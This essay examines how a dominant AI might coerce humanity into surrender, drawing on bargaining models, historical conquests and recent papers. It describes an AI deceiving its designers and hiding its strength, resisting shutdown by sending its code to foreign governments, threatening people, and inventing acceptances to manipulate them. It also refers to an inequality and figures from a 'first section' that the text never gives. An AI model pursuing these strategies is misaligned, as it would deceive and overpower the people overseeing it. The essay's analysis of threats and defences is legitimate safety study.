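If an AI made threats on its own behalf, no government could call them off. Suppose such an AI had shown decisive strength, perhaps by shutting down one country's power grid and armed forces in an afternoon. It might then promise safety and a comfortable life to every other government, company and person that complied early, and threaten those that held out with something much worse. Each could have good reason to accept, even if they would all have done better by refusing together.

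Writers on AI have argued for several parts of this scenario: that a fairly weak AI could win by recruiting human allies, that a dominant AI would gain more by taxing people than by ruining them, and that humans should surrender before being asked. The complete offer, with a deadline and worse terms for those who surrender late, is an inference from sieges and corporate takeover bids. Nobody has been able to test this inference on an AI that could carry out the threat.

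### Conquerors with few men

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues that a small force can sometimes conquer a large part of the world without a huge lead in technology. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses. Two years later he attacked the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers, promised the emperor that he came in peace, then took him hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, sometimes against enemies with more cannon.

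Kokotajlo thinks these men had better strategy and diplomacy than their opponents, and that an AI might need no more than that. He imagines a war between two groups of humans, only one of which has AI advisers. That group wins, but the advisers somehow end up as the real rulers, using the people who obey them to put down those who don't.

The obvious objection is that disease helped the conquerors. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and Pizarro arrived during an epidemic and a civil war. When readers pointed this out, Kokotajlo conceded that such conquests might require chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. His best counterexample is Afonso, who had no help from plague or civil war. But Afonso took ports without overthrowing the empires behind them, so his conquests are a weaker precedent for taking over the world.

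Many historians also give Cortés's local allies much of the credit for the fall of Tenochtitlan, so his conquest is a better example of dividing an empire than of a few men beating one. His allies resented Aztec rule, and he could offer to help them end it. According to Kokotajlo, the Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region. An AI could also look for people who would be glad to see a rival government fall, and those people would have the same reason to worry that it would later turn on them.

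### Why a bargain might fail

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses Fearon's bargaining model of war. In this model, two sides can either split a pot of resources or fight over it, which destroys some of it. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, each can expect 40% of the original pot from fighting. Both sides would do better with any split that gives each of them more than 40%.

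But if each side puts its own chance of winning at 0.8, each wants at least 0.64, and no split can satisfy both. Goldstein expects disagreements of this kind between AIs and humans. Test scores are little help in predicting who would win a war, and no such war has ever happened. People who think of AIs as docile tools may also assume that humans can't lose.

Even if the two sides agreed about the odds, they might not trust a deal to last. Goldstein points out that AIs are likely to keep getting stronger, so humans could expect them to demand more later and might prefer to fight now. A deal over an off switch is especially hard because the switch is a source of power. The side that gives way has less to bargain with next time, as Carthage did after it handed over its catapults.

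He also thinks a war with AIs would be hard to limit. Human armies observe limits partly because both sides have civilians, cities and prisoners to protect. An AI may have none of these, so humans would have nothing comparable to spare in return. Eighteenth-century besiegers also had garrisons of their own that needed good terms when besieged, but an AI might never have one.

Goldstein limits his argument to AIs of roughly human-level power. He says strategic models don't apply when the gap in power is vast, just as they don't apply to people stepping on ant-hills. So his argument covers the period before any AI is dominant. Once an AI was dominant, it and humans would probably agree about who would win a war, which would remove one cause of war, but the problem of trust would get worse.

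### What a predatory AI might leave people

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) assumes an AI that is much stronger than humans, does not care about their welfare, and wants something they own, such as zinc for making paperclips. He then weakens the humans' position step by step.

At first, humans can punish theft without too much harm to themselves, so the AI buys zinc rather than stealing it. Later, the AI is too strong to punish, but people can move to the territory of an equally strong rival AI. A patient AI then takes only part of what people produce, so that they don't leave.

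Thompson then considers an AI without rivals. People who lose everything have little reason to produce more, so the AI must choose between one large theft and a steady tax. Suppose taking everything would bring it 100 this year and 10 in every later year, while a tax would bring 40 every year. It should choose the tax if it values income a year later at more than two-thirds of the same income now. Yelü Chucai made the same argument to Ögedei for taxing northern China instead of emptying it. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers favour AIs designed to care only about the short term because such AIs may seek less power, but Thompson warns that they could be worse predators.

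In his bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing, so an AI that wants more has to pay in advance. If bought zinc is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring humans is worth 40, it will pay as long as waiting for delivery reduces the zinc's value by no more than a fifth.

Thompson thinks the worst outcome happens only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. He adds that a dominant AI might limit itself to a fixed tax, because people who trusted the limit would produce more. This tax is the closest he comes to a conqueror's terms, and it resembles the fixed measures of barley in Theodemir's treaty.

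All of this assumes that human output stays worth having, which Thompson defends in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage. An AI might be better than people at making zinc but have more valuable uses for its computing power. But people also take up land, energy and materials. If machines on the same land could produce more than the AI could collect from people in tax, it would want the land without the people, much like the faction that wanted to turn northern China into pasture.

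The threat to produce only for subsistence would also be hard to organise, because nearly everyone would have to carry it out, and a strong enough AI might force people to work. Thompson accepts that his model allows for slavery, and says a patient owner would provide food and medical care if that were profitable. His argument therefore gives more reason to think a dominant AI might keep people alive than to think it would offer them terms worth accepting.

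### Surrendering before anyone asks

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, focuses on an AI that attacks because it is afraid. He describes a situation in which humans and an AI could each destroy the other, and argues that trying to keep the AI under control might cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) explains how he gets from there to surrender. He treats the situation as an assurance game, in which both sides do best if both cooperate, but neither wants to cooperate alone. He concludes that humanity's best move is to surrender first, provided the AI is at least moderately likely to have cooperative motives.

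Suppose, for illustration, that peace is worth 100 to humans, war 40, and betrayal after a surrender 0. Surrender is then better than war if the chance that the AI is cooperative is above 0.4. Surrendering before the AI acts helps because even a well-meaning AI might strike if it feared an attack, and it would have little to fear from people who had already given up the means to attack it.

Mossakowski and Grass find this model too static, because humans can only attack or surrender and each side gets only one turn. They would rather loosen control over AIs gradually as the AIs prove cooperative, and negotiate a lasting peace. They also doubt that surrender would make humans look like worthwhile partners.

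They are right that a single turn leaves out most of the ways two sides learn to trust each other. But extra turns also help a hostile AI, which could behave well until the stakes were high enough, as Claude did in Payne's war games. And humans may not get another turn after they surrender. The gradual approach has a similar difficulty. Mossakowski and Grass admit that current AI development meets none of the conditions for the kind of cooperation they favour. Even developers can't tell what an AI's goals are, and AIs have no reason to think that humans are trying to promote their welfare.

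### Would an AI want a surrender?

An AI that could take whatever it wanted by force might not bother to make an offer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that bargains work when both sides benefit or when each could destroy the other. Even a predator has a reason to hold back, since it would starve if it hunted its prey to extinction. An AI that needed nothing from humans and could destroy them without risk to itself would have no such reason, and no fear of retaliation.

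An AI might also hide its strength until it had won. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that an AI with goals of its own would have an incentive to deceive its designers, and that people could stop it only before it became superintelligent. The horsemen around Zarnuq wanted the town to see them, but an AI that revealed its strength too early would give people a reason to switch it off while they still could.

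A formal model still gives some reason to expect an offer. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) describes an AI that earns a reward *r* in each period until humans shut it down. It can instead seize control for good, at a one-off loss. Suppose the chance of a shutdown is 1 per cent in each period, and the AI values each period's reward at 99 per cent of the one before. Staying under human control is then worth about 50*r* to it, and seizing control is worth 99*r* minus the loss. So it fights if the loss is below about 49*r*.

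Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible with an AI that loses nothing by attempting a takeover. But under his formula, if humans permanently gave up the off switch, continued peace would be worth 100*r* to the AI, more than it could get from a war, even one in which it lost nothing. This implies, though Saklakov doesn't discuss it, that an AI whose only conflict with humans was over the off switch would much prefer their surrender to a war. The inference depends on the model's assumptions that every takeover succeeds and that humans use nothing the AI wants.

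An AI could also leave Earth. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) argues that an AI that could realistically become independent beyond Earth would have less reason to start an early war with humans. Such an AI might only need humans to stay out of its way for a while.

### Strength and relief

If an AI made the offer, people could weigh it with the inequality from the first section, but several of the inequality's terms would look different.

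A human conqueror could lower people's estimate of *h*, their chance of holding out, by parading his army. An AI's strength might consist mostly of software, which people can't see, so they could reasonably suspect a bluff until the AI proved its strength. It would probably have to do that by causing some damage, which might show defenders which weakness to repair. Experts disagree about whether a superintelligent AI could disarm a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat the attempt.

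The chance of outside relief is a bigger difference. Leiden could hope for a fleet from Rotterdam, but if an AI threatened the whole world at once, no outside army could come to help. Help would have to come from countries the AI had not yet reached, from other AIs, or from a failure of the AI itself, which would be as hard to plan on as Möngke's death at Diaoyucheng. The rival AIs in Thompson's model might rescue people or just take a smaller share.

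### Better terms than freedom

Most conquerors could offer a town little more than the life it already had, in safety. An AI might offer cures for diseases, a generous income and a life without work, which some people would value above political independence. The table uses the first section's figures, with freedom worth 100 and defeat after a fight worth 0, and adds a lavish offer worth 150. As before, *a* is the chance that the conqueror keeps the terms and *s* is their value.

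| The offer | *a* | *s* | Resistance pays if *h* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and trusted | 0.9 | 60 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary and distrusted | 0.3 | 60 | 0.18 |
| Lavish and distrusted | 0.3 | 150 | 0.45 |
| Lavish and half-trusted | 0.5 | 150 | 0.75 |
| Lavish and trusted | 0.9 | 150 | Never, even if holding out is certain |

A generous offer can therefore make up for a good deal of distrust. But German prisoners refused to believe true pictures of other prisoners playing billiards, so a very generous offer might also lower *a*.

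The AI would also need a continuing reason to provide all this. A king who lived on taxes needed farmers every year, and later their children. An AI might need people to run power stations and build machines only until it had enough robots to do that work. Its interest in keeping people comfortable could then end, and it could know in advance when this would happen without them knowing.

An AI could also control *t*, the value of losing after a fight, more closely than Wellington did at Badajoz. It could record when each person complied and treat them accordingly, and it would have no unpaid soldiers who might mutiny if denied plunder. It might still have trouble controlling its subordinates. Thompson mentions an argument by the economist Joshua Gans that an AI might refrain from seizing everything because it could not control the other AIs it would need to do it.

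### A promise with no record behind it

An AI might have behaved well for years before it made its first demand, but humans would have been able to switch it off throughout those years.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine a similar problem between states. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival if powerful AI made it dominant. They think this would be very difficult if everyone knew that dominance was coming, though easier if rivals doubted it. A state's conduct while others can still punish it is weak evidence of what it will do once they can't. Making a large sacrifice now to prove good intentions doesn't help much either, because an aggressive state would gladly do the same, since it has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack. A government's intentions can also change once it has overwhelming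 power.

All three difficulties seem to apply to a dominant AI, although Patell and Guest don't make that comparison. An AI can also be replaced by its successor. They note that a guarantee built into one system is of limited use if that system helps to build another without it. People who surrendered to one version of an AI would want to know whether the next version would honour the terms. (The people of Takrit had a treaty until a later governor tore it up.)

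Outsiders could in principle examine an AI's software. If people learned to read an AI's aims reliably, it could prove its good faith in a way that Chinggis Khan could not. They can't yet do this, and a dominant AI could refuse the inspection or show them a different system.

### A separate offer for everyone

The Rabshakeh had to shout one speech to everybody on the wall, but an AI could talk privately with millions of people at once and offer each of them something different, such as medicine for a sick child or a promise not to reveal a secret.

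Private offers might be less effective than they seem, because one defender's surrender pushes the others to surrender sooner only if they know about it. Secrecy also weakened the monopolist in Landeo and Spier's experiments. An AI would therefore do best to keep the terms private and publicise the acceptances. It could also invent acceptances by telling each person that their neighbours had already signed.

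Rendall and colleagues repeat a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor that resembles the bonus for the first town to submit. An AI in danger of being shut down could send copies of its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments that have little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. Each government would have to wonder why an AI able to do that would let anyone else rule, but it might also worry that its neighbour had received the same offer.

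### What would make refusal rational

If people had no chance of holding out, the inequality would reduce to comparing *a·s* with *t*. Any chance that the AI would keep decent terms would then favour surrender, unless it treated people who refused just as well. Anything that would make refusal rational therefore has to be in place before the AI becomes dominant.

Credible help has the largest effect, because it raises *h* directly. Goldstein suggests that countries could commit in advance to intervene if AIs tried to seize power in a weak state. Vienna's allies had made that kind of promise before its siege began. Against an AI, help might also include other AIs still under human control, or power and water systems that people could run without AI.

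If the defenders made pledges to each other, a dominant AI would have to offer more to get any of them to defect early. Millions of people can't all sign a pledge, but the AI would depend most on the governments and companies that controlled data centres, chip factories, electricity and weapons. They could agree to publish any offer they received, punish separate deals, and compensate a member that turned down a good offer. The AI could still approach their employees one at a time, so the pledge would also have to give employees a reason to report offers.

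The hardest task is checking the AI's promises. Patell and Guest suggest several methods for states that might be adapted to an AI. A country could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. It could also keep many of its AI chips under the control of a foreign government, which would seize or destroy them if the country broke its word. The equivalent for an AI would be for humans to keep physical control of the machines it runs on. That would give them leverage only if the AI had no copies elsewhere, and Patell and Guest think that even proving a country has no hidden AI systems might require tracking large amounts of its computing power. They also warn that a powerful enough aggressor might take the chips back by force. It would have to do so at the moment it broke its promise, before the foreign government noticed and destroyed them.
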